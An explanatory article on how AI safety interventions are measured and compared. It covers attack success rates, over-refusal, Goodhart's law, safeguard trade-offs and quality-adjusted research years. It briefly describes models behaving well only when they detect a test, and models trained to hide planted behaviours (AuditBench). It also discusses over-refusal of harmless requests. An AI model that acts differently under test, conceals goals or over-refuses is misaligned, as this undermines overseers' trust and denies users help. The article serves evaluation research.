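# Standard metrics for comparing AI safety interventions, and how they are gamed

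## What is an AI safety intervention, and why is its effect hard to see?

An AI safety intervention is any deliberate step meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The harms range from everyday ones, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, to disasters that have never happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design. Companies, governments, charities and universities all take such steps, and the steps have little in common. A developer may add a technical safeguard, such as a filter that blocks chatbot requests about making dangerous pathogens. It may also adopt a company practice, such as holding back each new model until outside experts have tried to break its protections. A California law, SB 53, requires developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks (documents on how they plan to manage serious risks) and to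 report safety incidents. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative runs a summer research fellowship to train people who want to work on AI safety.

Anyone with money or authority to allocate would like to know which AI safety interventions do the most good. Evaluators try to answer this with a metric set, which is a fixed list of measurements, with agreed definitions, that they take of every intervention they compare.

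There are many interventions to compare. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, George and colleagues, 2025) identifies 831 separate actions in 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research organisations published between 2023 and 2025. It sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories. The examples in the table come from its online version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*.

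| Category | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | outside audits, release in stages, monitoring for misuse |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | risk committees, whistleblower protection, triggers for pausing a release |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | model documentation, incident reports, access for researchers |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | training on human feedback, input and output filters, protection against theft of a model |
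| Not classified | 16 (2%) | "safety culture", "avoiding hype" |

The counts show only how often the 13 frameworks list a kind of action, not how useful it is. Testing and auditing has 127 entries, while model alignment, which covers methods for training a model to follow human values and intentions, has 9. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how actions interact. However, they define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", which assumes that the action works. "Meant to reduce" is safer wording when the effect is still in question.

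The catalogue shows two more difficulties in comparing interventions. First, frameworks use the same label for different things. "Red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) involves different people and different work from one document to the next, so a checklist would treat different activities as the same. Second, none of the 23 subcategories covers training researchers or funding their work, such as the Cambridge Boston fellowship that paid for one author's share of the taxonomy.

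### From the activity to the harm prevented

For the pathogen filter, the activity is the engineers' work of writing it, training it on examples and connecting it to the chatbot. The output is a working filter that blocks some of the requests that reach it. The company then tests the filter. Staff send, say, 500 requests for dangerous information, many of them disguised, and count the harmful answers. The share of these requests that get a harmful answer is the attack success rate. Suppose it falls from 40% to 5%. That rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the true outcome they care about. The true outcome is the harm that the filter prevents in the world, in this case illness from attacks that would otherwise have happened.

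Any step in this chain can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The engineers may finish a filter that works in English but misses requests in a language rare in its training data. A filter that does well in the test may stop an attacker who then finds the same information in a textbook or gets it from another company's model. Or the attacker may have lacked the laboratory skill to use the information, in which case the filter prevented no harm. A filter that blocks every question about biology gets a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it also turns away students and doctors. Refusing harmless requests because they look harmful is called over-refusal, and the attack success rate does not measure it.

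An explainer from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the choices an evaluator faces when testing for this same risk, that a model might help a non-expert make a bioweapon. If the question is whether the model can write sound protocols for making dangerous agents, a test of biological knowledge is an obvious measure. If the question is whether the model helps someone plan an attack, it makes more sense to time people as they draft a plan, some with the model and some without. Neither measure observes a real attack, because no one would stage one as a test.

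Researchers judge a proxy by its construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a test measures the property it is named after. That property is called the construct. "Safety" is an awkward construct because it covers so much. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looks for a narrower one, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, because a single set of test questions might be able to measure it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as having a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, because researchers turn an abstract idea into test scenarios and then reduce the answers to a number. In the filter example, 500 requests represent "safe against biological misuse," and the answers to them are reduced to 5%.

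*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, splits construct validity into several questions that all apply to the filter test. One is whether the 500 requests cover the kinds of dangerous request that people make, which is called content validity. The matching idea for a whole metric set is coverage, the share of what matters that the set measures. Another question is whether the score moves with other tests of refusal and not with tests of something else, such as general skill. A third is whether the score predicts what the filter will do with real users. A test can return 5% every time and still fail on every count, so repeatability is necessary but far from sufficient.

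### Four obstacles to seeing the true outcome

For some interventions, researchers can count the harm directly, which is simpler than using proxies. A company that wants to know whether a warning label protects its users from scams can show the label to half of them and count the victims in each half. Four obstacles, often present together, make direct counting difficult for the harms that worry safety researchers most.

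The worst harms are rare or have never happened, so even an achievement as great as halving their risk would barely show in the historical record. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is 1 in 100 and the filter halves it to 1 in 200. (These figures are invented; nobody knows the real ones.) The chance of ten years without an attack is then about 95% with the filter (0.995 to the tenth power) and about 90% without it (0.99 to the tenth power). Because ten years without an attack is likely either way, observing it should raise the odds that the filter works by a factor of only about 1.05.

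An intervention's effect can also take years to appear. Someone who finishes a research fellowship this year may do their most useful work in ten years, on AI systems that nobody has built yet, but the funder has to decide about next summer's fellowship now. If the funder waits for evidence, it may be out of date when it arrives, because AI systems change from month to month and the results of a slow intervention may be about systems no longer in use.

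Even when a harm is common and immediate, an intervention's effect on it is hard to measure. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention, and we can observe only the first. Medical researchers use a control group to estimate the second, but that is hard to do for a law that binds every developer in a territory on the same day. Evaluators of AI models come closest with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one. The results are noisy. CSET cites a 2024 study of biological attack planning by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND, in which the participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. Even a flawless uplift study would still involve volunteers planning on paper, so it could not establish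 what a determined attacker would have done if one method were blocked.

Tests also differ from real use. A tester works through a list, while a real user can rephrase a refused request or break it into small steps that each look harmless. Results also vary with the testers, and even with their mood on the day. Models have become better at telling tests from ordinary use, so a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Its score will then overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

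### When the proxy becomes the target

Everyone therefore works with proxies, and a rough proxy can be good enough as long as nobody gains by pushing it up for its own sake. Goodhart's law describes the problem that starts when somebody does. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

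Goodhart's own wording is more exact. He wrote that the regularity collapses, meaning that the number no longer tracks what it used to, though the number itself may be correct.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) gives an everyday example from across the United Kingdom. Ambulance response time was linked to survival. In Scottish data from the 1990s, 6% of cardiac-arrest patients whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that reaching them in 8 or 5 minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%. The government set a target for ambulances to reach 75% of calls that might be life-threatening within 8 minutes. From 2002 the target counted heavily in England's public "star ratings", and the chief executive of a service with no stars could lose their job. Three English services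 met the target in 2000–01, and by 2004–05, 26 out of 31 did.

Some of that rise was fictitious. When health inspectors plotted the number of calls by response time, some services showed a jump at 8 minutes and a drop immediately after, instead of the gradual decline the inspectors expected. Staff in about a third of services had "corrected" times by hand, and the graphs suggested that those calls had really taken a little over 8 minutes.

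Raising a score without improving the true outcome is called gaming. It causes distortion, a gap between the proxy and the true outcome that opens or grows because someone rewards the proxy. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point". In one of their examples, English family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and in many cases patients could not book further ahead than that. The figures the doctors reported could all be true. Bevan and Hood are writing about managers who react to a target, but gaming in the wider sense does not require intent. A training process that adjusts an AI system until its test score rises will raise the score whether or not the system becomes safer.

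Honest measurement error leaves a different pattern in the ambulance records. One service had spikes in its response times at every whole minute because staff were entering many of the times by hand and rounding them. The service gained nothing by reporting seven minutes or nine, so the reward cannot explain the spikes there. To test the suspicious services, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00, then used it to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. For most of the services where they judged the break significant, the actual number was outside the range where it should fall 95% of the time.

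Honest errors and gaming need different remedies. Better clocks fix rounding and more data averages out random slips, but neither removes the incentive to game, which grows as the stakes rise. Loose definitions fall between honest error and gaming. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold across services. This may have been honest disagreement, and inspectors found hard evidence of deliberate reclassification only once. But loose definitions also make cheating easier, which is one reason a set of metrics needs agreed definitions.

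Even so, Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the star ratings did make English ambulances faster. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's figures by at most 6%, against gains of up to 20% since 1999. Wales and Scotland had the same target without the star ratings, and from 2004 their services reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. Faster ambulances may not have saved more patients. To check, Bevan and Hamblin endorse recording how often patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest, and asking questions if that rate does not improve along with the response times. An evaluator of the pathogen filter has no second measure like this to check the score against.

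## Which measurements are needed to compare technical safeguards?

A technical safeguard changes what an AI system does, for example by retraining the model, adding instructions to every request or filtering prompts before they reach the model. Technical safeguards are the easiest interventions to compare because an evaluator can run the same prompts with and without the safeguard.

Comparing safeguards takes more than the attack success rate, which fell from 40% to 5% in the pathogen filter example. A useful set of metrics also includes over-refusal, retained ability (how well the model still does ordinary work), robustness to changed inputs, and cost, with the statistical uncertainty of each result.

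### One small model, seven versions

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, took LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and tried six ways of making it follow a written safety policy. The simplest is to put the policy into the prompt. The other five retrain the model:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers that follow the policy.
- GRPO+Policy uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model scores them against the policy, and training makes the better answers more likely.
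- AlphaAlign, another reinforcement-learning method, encourages the model to reason about safety.
- NSPO limits the changes that training can make, in order to protect general skills.
- PolicyAlign, the team's own method, trains the model to answer without the policy as it would answer with the policy in view.

| Version | Harmful answers, % (lower is better) | Harmless prompts answered, % (higher is better) | Ability, % (higher is better) |
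|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.32 | 92.0 | 24.74 |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.16 | 68.8 | 25.14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.62 | 73.2 | 21.25 |
| AlphaAlign | 6.05 | 82.4 | 23.37 |
| NSPO | 6.35 | 83.6 | 24.30 |
| GRPO+Policy | 5.61 | 79.4 | 24.77 |
| PolicyAlign | 4.73 | 90.0 | 24.82 |

The first column of scores is the average attack success rate on four tests. The second comes from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal using harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Wu and colleagues report the share of these prompts that the model answers in full, so a high score means little over-refusal. Ability is the average accuracy on three exams in general knowledge, science and mathematics.

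Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO+Policy produce harmful answers at nearly the same rate (5.62% and 5.61%), so that measure alone barely distinguishes them. But the fine-tuned model fails to fully answer 26.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 20.6% for GRPO+Policy. It has also lost more ability, with the largest loss in mathematics. Out of 500 problems, the original model solves 97, GRPO+Policy 99 and the fine-tuned model 69.

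### Effect on harm, and robustness to changed inputs

Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO+Policy nearly tie on average harm, but each does better on a different test. Supervised fine-tuning produces fewer harmful answers on WildJailbreak, where many of the requests are disguised (9.50% against 12.26%), while GRPO+Policy produces fewer on AdvBench, where the requests are blunt (0% against 2.12%). The original model also scores 2.12% on AdvBench, so supervised fine-tuning did not lower the rate on that test. An evaluator should therefore publish each test's result as well as the average.

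Disguised requests matter because a safeguard that works on one wording may fail on another. The original model gives harmful answers to only 4.15% of requests in StrongREJECT, another set of direct requests, but to 38.60% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would conclude that the model hardly needs a safeguard, and that putting the policy in the prompt works as well as PolicyAlign, since both reduce the rate to 0.32% on StrongREJECT. On WildJailbreak, the rate is 22.71% with the policy in the prompt and 11.18% with PolicyAlign.

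*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) makes the same point about filters that match set word patterns. A developer who tests such a filter on a fixed list of prompts reports "wording-coverage, not behaviour-coverage".

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) measures this weakness with the generalisation gap, which is a trained model's score on new prompts from a familiar dataset minus its score on prompts from other datasets. In the paper's tests, LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, lost much of its safety on unfamiliar data when trained with a method called ORPO. A small gap alone does not show that a method works well, because a method that fails equally on both kinds of prompt has a gap of zero.

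The measured effect of a safeguard also depends on the baseline. Developers often stack safeguards, and *Defenses at Odds* (2026) measures the effect of the second against a model that already has the first. Suppose one safeguard cuts harmful answers from 40% to 10% and a second cuts them to 8%. The second safeguard lowered the rate by 2 percentage points, but a comparison with the original model would credit it with all 32.

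A good metric set records how useful the harmful answers are as well as how many there are. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some attacks in adversarial testing made the model much less capable, lowering its score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past the safeguard this way may get a poor answer, but a simple count would treat that answer as just as bad as a useful one.

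### Over-refusal, retained ability and cost

To measure over-refusal, an evaluator needs harmless prompts that look dangerous, because an ordinary question, such as one about pasta, rarely activates a safeguard and will get much the same answer with or without one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses such prompts, in English and five other languages, to compare four models with versions that had their refusal mechanism removed. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The paper's "Safety Cost" is how often the judge preferred the answer from the version without the refusal mechanism.

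For Google's Gemma-3, this penalty was on average 19.3 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it was 10.9 points higher. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary instructions, the gap shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and vanished for Qwen2.5 (−0.1). If they had used only ordinary instructions, they would have found that the penalty from Qwen2.5's safeguards was no higher in other languages than in English.

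Counting refusals would also have missed much of the loss in helpfulness. On two of the three tests, the models with safeguards refused only slightly more often than the versions without, and in most settings the difference was close to zero. The models with safeguards lost comparisons mainly because their answers were less practical or less complete. XSTest scores like those in the table above can miss this, because an answer with little practical detail may still count as a full answer.

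A low Safety Cost can also mean that safeguards aren't working. Alibaba's Qwen3 had a lower Safety Cost in other languages than in English, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to safeguards that often failed to activate in those languages. Evaluators therefore need to report over-refusal scores alongside harm scores.

The differences between languages are better evidence than the absolute costs. A Safety Cost of 50% would mean that the judge had no overall preference, and most costs were lower. For Gemma-3 in English they ranged from 7.5% to 24%, so the judge usually preferred the version with safeguards. One possible reason is that removing the refusal mechanism also damaged the model, since Gemma-3's average score on general tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2. The judge may also have favoured longer answers. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the language gaps fell to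 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

Ordinary tasks belong in the metric set as a test of retained ability. Retraining can damage skills unrelated to safety, as it did to the fine-tuned model's mathematics. The tasks must also suit the model's ability. GPQA-Diamond, one of the three exams in the PolicyAlign table, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. All seven versions of the small model score below that. Their GPQA results are therefore almost useless for measuring lost ability, yet they make up a third of the average.

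The computation a safeguard adds and the harmless requests it refuses can decide whether anyone uses it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built filters that cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) states that these two burdens limited the system's practical use. An intermediate design more than halved successful attacks but needed 50% more computation. The final design screens every exchange with a check that needs little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. It adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

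Safeguards also use compute at different times. Putting a policy in the prompt needs no training, but the model has to process the policy with every request. Retraining takes more compute at the start and adds none per request. Wu and colleagues report an average training time across methods of about 10 GPU-hours for models with 7 billion parameters and 16 for those with 14 billion, but these averages don't show which method needs the least compute.

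### Uncertainty and fair comparison

The PolicyAlign table has no error bars, so readers have to work out which differences are real. The 0.01-point difference between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO+Policy is too small to treat as real. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, so a single changed answer moves that test's score by 0.32 points and the average of the four tests by 0.08 points, eight times the difference between the two methods.

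The 6.2-point difference on XSTest may be due to chance. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts. If Wu and colleagues used all of them, and if the two scores were independent samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 7.4 points either way. The same calculation for mathematics gives a margin of about 23 problems, so the 30-problem gap there is probably a real difference.

When two versions answer the same prompts, their scores are not independent, because some prompts are hard for both. Comparing the results prompt by prompt removes this shared variation and usually gives a narrower margin of error, but it requires the individual results, which a table of averages does not contain.

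*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) makes such a comparison as part of a protocol for testing methods fairly. It studies two ways of controlling refusal by altering a model's internal activity as it runs. One uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into thousands of features. Researchers hope that adjusting only the features linked to refusal will change little else. The other, dense steering, shifts the whole pattern of activity in one direction. Most of the experiments weaken refusal to see how precisely each method controls it, so in those, more harmful answers mean a stronger effect.

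Luo and colleagues matched the strength of the two methods in two ways to make the comparison fair. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, they first set both methods to produce about the same rate of harmful answers. The remaining differences were at most 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. They then set both methods to disturb the model's activity by the same total amount. In this comparison, the sparse method produced 6.6 to 10.4 points more harmful answers, so its precision seemed to give it a clear advantage.

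Dense steering won because the comparison was unfair. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Dense steering spread its disturbance over all of them, while the sparse method concentrated the same total on one. When Luo and colleagues applied dense steering to that layer alone, the sparse method produced fewer harmful answers at all three strengths, by 3.4, 5.8 and 28.6 points. They ran this fairer test on only one model, so the reversal may not hold for others.

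The margin of error comes from a paired bootstrap on 960 test cases, each with a result for both methods. A computer draws 960 cases at random from this list, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the methods. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The intervals for all three differences in the reversed result excluded zero.

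The protocol also accounts for incoherent text. At its highest setting, the sparse method left only 31% of the outputs coherent, and an automatic judge labelled some of the gibberish as unsafe. Luo and colleagues therefore counted an answer as harmful only if it was both unsafe and coherent. One person checked a sample by hand and found that all 30 of the "unsafe" but incoherent outputs from the highest setting were gibberish, while 25 of 30 coherent ones from a lower setting were really harmful. Incoherent text can also make a safeguard look better than it is, because a model reduced to gibberish may have a very low attack success rate.

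The protocol has a second judge because the coherence check did not catch everything. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the first judge counted 47.7% of the sparse method's answers as harmful. The second judge, which checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request, counted 0.8%. For dense steering, the two judges gave 42.3% and 36.3%, so which method looked stronger depended on the judge.

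Luo and colleagues also tested strengthening refusal, which is the direction that matters for a safeguard. Gemma-2-9B originally complied with 90.8% of the harmful requests. When both methods disturbed the model's internals equally, the sparse method cut this to 11.7% and dense steering to 29.1%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70% to 39.8% with the sparse method and only to 67.5% with dense steering. If the target is instead harmful compliance of 30% or less, dense steering lowers mathematics accuracy by about 3 percentage points and the sparse method by 19. Comparing side effects at matched levels of harm is more useful here, since a developer cares about harm and ability and has no reason to care about internal disturbance.

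A single ability test can miss those side effects. As a control, Luo and colleagues switched off 1,600 features at random. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 69.2% to 68.1%, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 70.0% to 38.3%.

### Three ways to combine the results

A developer has to choose a safeguard, and the measurements may rank the options differently. PolicyAlign is the easy top choice in the PolicyAlign table. It beats the other four retrained versions on all three measures, so it ranks above them under any sensible rule. It is also the team's own method, which is a reason to want an outside test. The order of the other six versions depends on the rule, which matters if PolicyAlign is not available.

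| Rule | First choice | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | NSPO (67.18) | AlphaAlign (66.57), GRPO+Policy (66.19), original model (65.81), supervised fine-tuning (62.94), policy in the prompt (61.93) |
| Weighted sum, 80% on harm, 10% on each of the others | GRPO+Policy (85.93) | AlphaAlign (85.74), NSPO (85.71), supervised fine-tuning (84.95), policy in the prompt (82.87), original model (76.22) |
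| Minimum bars: at most 10% harmful, at least 80% of harmless prompts answered, at least 24% ability | NSPO | no other version passes |
| The same bars, but 79% of harmless prompts answered | GRPO+Policy, which has the lower harm score | NSPO also passes |
| Trade-off curve | no single winner | only supervised fine-tuning drops out |

A weighted sum converts harm into a score where higher is better (100 minus the attack success rate), multiplies each measure by its weight and adds the results. The total is easy to read, but it depends on the choice of weights, which is a value judgement. With equal weights, the original model, which has no safeguard added, scores higher than the model with supervised fine-tuning. With 80% of the weight on harm, the original model ranks last.

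Different users can reasonably want different weights. *HARP* (2026), which proposes a weighted rule for choosing a defence, suggests that a customer-support service will care more about usefulness and speed than a high-security financial service would. A final score is a problem when it hides the choice of weights. *Think Before You Code* (2026) gives the same score to a model that writes working but unsafe code without identifying the danger and to one that identifies the danger but produces no valid code. That score is unsuitable for someone who would rather have no program than a dangerous one.

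Even with equal weights, measures whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. Among the six versions, the scores for harmless prompts vary by 23 points and those for ability by less than 4, so ability hardly affects the ranking. If the evaluator first rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1, GRPO+Policy moves up to second, almost level with NSPO.

One remedy is to try many weights. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) recalculates its ranking of four AI judges with 2,000 random sets of weights to see whether the order holds. Varying the weights in the same way for all seven versions in the PolicyAlign table puts PolicyAlign first in about 88% of possible weightings. The original model ranks first in nearly all the remaining weightings, and only when harm gets less than about 12% of the weight.

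Minimum bars suit requirements that nobody should trade away. For example, mathematical skill doesn't make up for helping people build weapons. But a bar treats a narrow miss as a total failure. GRPO+Policy misses the 80% bar by 0.6 points, or about two prompts out of 250, and lowering the bar to 79% changes the winner. A version that barely passes also gets the same result as one that passes easily.

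A trade-off curve includes every option that no other option beats on all measures, and the user chooses among them. Of the six versions, it excludes only supervised fine-tuning, which GRPO+Policy beats on all three measures. But the difference on harm is only 0.01 points, and one different answer on StrongREJECT could put supervised fine-tuning back on the curve. The curve therefore needs error margins as much as the other rules do.

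Safeguards with adjustable strength need tests at several settings. *Safety Game* (2025), which compares rules for choosing among a model's possible answers, points out that a fixed safety threshold gives only one point on the curve. Varying a limit on risk traces the whole curve from the same scores.

The three rules can be combined. A developer can set pass/fail thresholds for the few results that would rule out a release, then compare the remaining options on a trade-off curve with error margins. A weighted sum is reasonable if its author publishes the weights and shows how much they can change before a different option ranks first.

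### Should safety research have standard scores?

All of this assumes that evaluators know what they want to measure, which some researchers doubt is true of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Marks argues for a standard score for alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad behaviour. He contrasts auditing with the design of model architectures, where researchers agree that better text prediction for a given amount of computation is progress. Without such a score, he argues, newcomers do not know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and the field defers to a few leaders.

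He proposes planting a hidden behaviour in a model and letting an AI agent look for it. If the agent finds hidden behaviours more often with a new tool, the tool is useful. Researchers would compete to raise the agent's success rate on a shared set of test models.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argued that great science often introduces new concepts that existing metrics cannot measure. Nobody could have listed in advance the problems in biology that Darwin's theory would solve, because that was about as hard as finding the theory. He also thinks it is healthy for junior researchers to be unsure what to work on in a confusing field. Their job is to understand misalignment, and he thinks "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they would draw these researchers towards somebody else's poor proxy.

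Marks agreed with that last point. He answered that he was proposing one particular metric, reached after long work on auditing, and that Ngo should say what was wrong with it. He also rejected the idea that measurement and understanding conflict. A good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem that nobody else can. Physicists in 1945 proved they understood the atom by making a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

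Other researchers raised specific problems. Fabien Roger expected most auditing methods to succeed on a given test model either almost always or almost never, so he thought a tool that raised the success rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than one that obviously helps. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the misaligned systems he fears most. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so they are easy to catch by ordinary questioning. Good test models also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated an early one took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though he thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3.

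Marks and others later built a version of the proposed test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models, then trained the models not to confess. Their agent tried 13 sets of tools. It found the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time with only ordinary conversation, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. This measure is generous because the agent could make up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

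The results partly support both sides. Some tools reliably revealed evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent, which used them too little or could not separate useful clues from noise. Judging those tools by their output alone would have overrated them, so the standard test was informative. But some of the gains were as abrupt as Roger expected. In one group of models, one tool raised detection of hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%, a jump that an average over all the models would hide.

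Ngo's objection is weaker against comparisons like PolicyAlign's. He accepts that some people should do engineering, by which he means work towards a known measure, and reducing harmful answers without losing useful ones fits that description. His objection is stronger against auditing, where the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody has thought of. Researchers devised and planted every behaviour in AuditBench, so a rising score cannot show that the tools would find behaviours nobody has thought of.

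## Can one unit rank research grants, training courses and policy measures?

A funder with $1 million may have to choose between a filter, a summer fellowship and a reporting law. Attack success rate is not a useful way to compare them, because the fellowship and the law do not change how a model answers a prompt. Health economists face a similar problem and use the quality-adjusted life year, which puts a hip replacement and a vaccine on one scale. People in AI safety have tried to build a common scale from years of useful research, the probability of catastrophe, and expert opinion.

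### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published models that measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability for the field of machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Weights convert all other research into this unit:

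- **Researcher type:** a scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
- **Ability:** the average machine-learning researcher counts as 1, and someone ten times as good counts as 10.
- **Relevance:** adversarial robustness counts as 1. Research on trojans (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) counts as 10, and research that the Center thinks has little to do with safety counts as 0.

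The model multiplies these weights for each participant in a programme. It adjusts for how productive the person is at each age, how likely they are to stay in AI, and how far in the future the work is, then adds up the results over 60 years. It then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme. The programme's score is the total for all participants divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

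The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60, so the expected output is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the programme, their research would have a relevance of 0, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs across the ten students, or 58 per $1 million.

The full model gives these estimates:

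| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Paying a PhD student for 5 years (for comparison) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a talented scientist for 1 year (for comparison) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
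| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| A cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| A prize for research on AI that avoids seeking power (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

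The top score is about 6,000 times the bottom one. The social event scores well partly because it cost less than $20 per guest, but its 150 QARYs also depend on several assumptions. About 300 people attended, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The average guest counts as about 2.2 scientists, because many were professors and each professor counts as ten. The model covers 60 years and assumes that the event raised the relevance of the average guest's research by about 0.05, from 0.21 to 0.26. Adjustments for age, career changes and delay then divide the total by about 14. The result (300 × 2.2 × 0.05 × 60 ÷ 14) is about 140 QARYs, close to the published figure.

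The 0.05 is the weakest of these numbers. The Center asked people who knew the programmes how participants' research had changed, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". If the event had a tenth of the assumed effect, its score would be 2,900 and the real workshop would score higher. The Center estimates that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold. With errors that large, the top-ranked programme is likely to be one whose effect the model overestimates.

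Even if the score is right, nobody could spend $1 million at that rate. The money would pay for about 190 such events, and too few conferences attract enough professors to host them all. The Center makes a milder version of this point, saying that socials scale less well than workshops and prizes, so a funder with a large budget would want a mixture.

The hypothetical prize shows how much the choice of topic matters. It is the Trojan Detection Challenge with $15,000 less prize money and a topic that the Center weights at 100 instead of 10. These changes raise the score from 390 to 9,900. A funder who disagreed with the Center about which research is useful would rank the same programmes differently, even using the same costs and attendance figures.

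Timing explains much of the low score for Atlas. Before the model adjusts for productivity, career changes and delay, Atlas adds 3,100 QARYs, more than the social event's 2,100. These adjustments divide the Atlas figure by about 72, because high-school students won't do most of their research for many years. The Center treats research as worth 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, one research year now is worth about six that start eight years from now (1 ÷ 0.8⁸), roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD.

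The Center justifies the discount by arguing that new research fields grow quickly, so early work attracts more people. It suggests that if the study of models' internal workings had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. It is also reasonable to hold the opposite view, that later work is worth more, because the best safety research may need more advanced models than exist today. If the value of research rises by 20% a year, one research year now is worth only 0.23 of a research year in eight years' time (1 ÷ 1.2⁸). Switching from the Center's view to this one makes the later research about 26 times as valuable relative to research now, which is more than enough to put undergraduate stipends (340) ahead of the prize (390).

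QARYs also count only research, so, as the Center acknowledges, they give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. Someone who spent a year helping to pass California's SB 53 would score zero, even if the law prevented more harm than all the programmes in the table. The Center suggests setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but choosing that rate would require judging how much those goods are worth relative to research, which is the comparison the unit was supposed to provide.

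An evaluator can check some of the inputs afterwards. Costs and attendance are on record, and publications show who stayed in research and what they worked on. To work out how much of this the programme caused, the evaluator has to compare participants with similar people who did not take part. No record can show whether trojans research is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness research, or whether a professor is worth a hundred PhD students.

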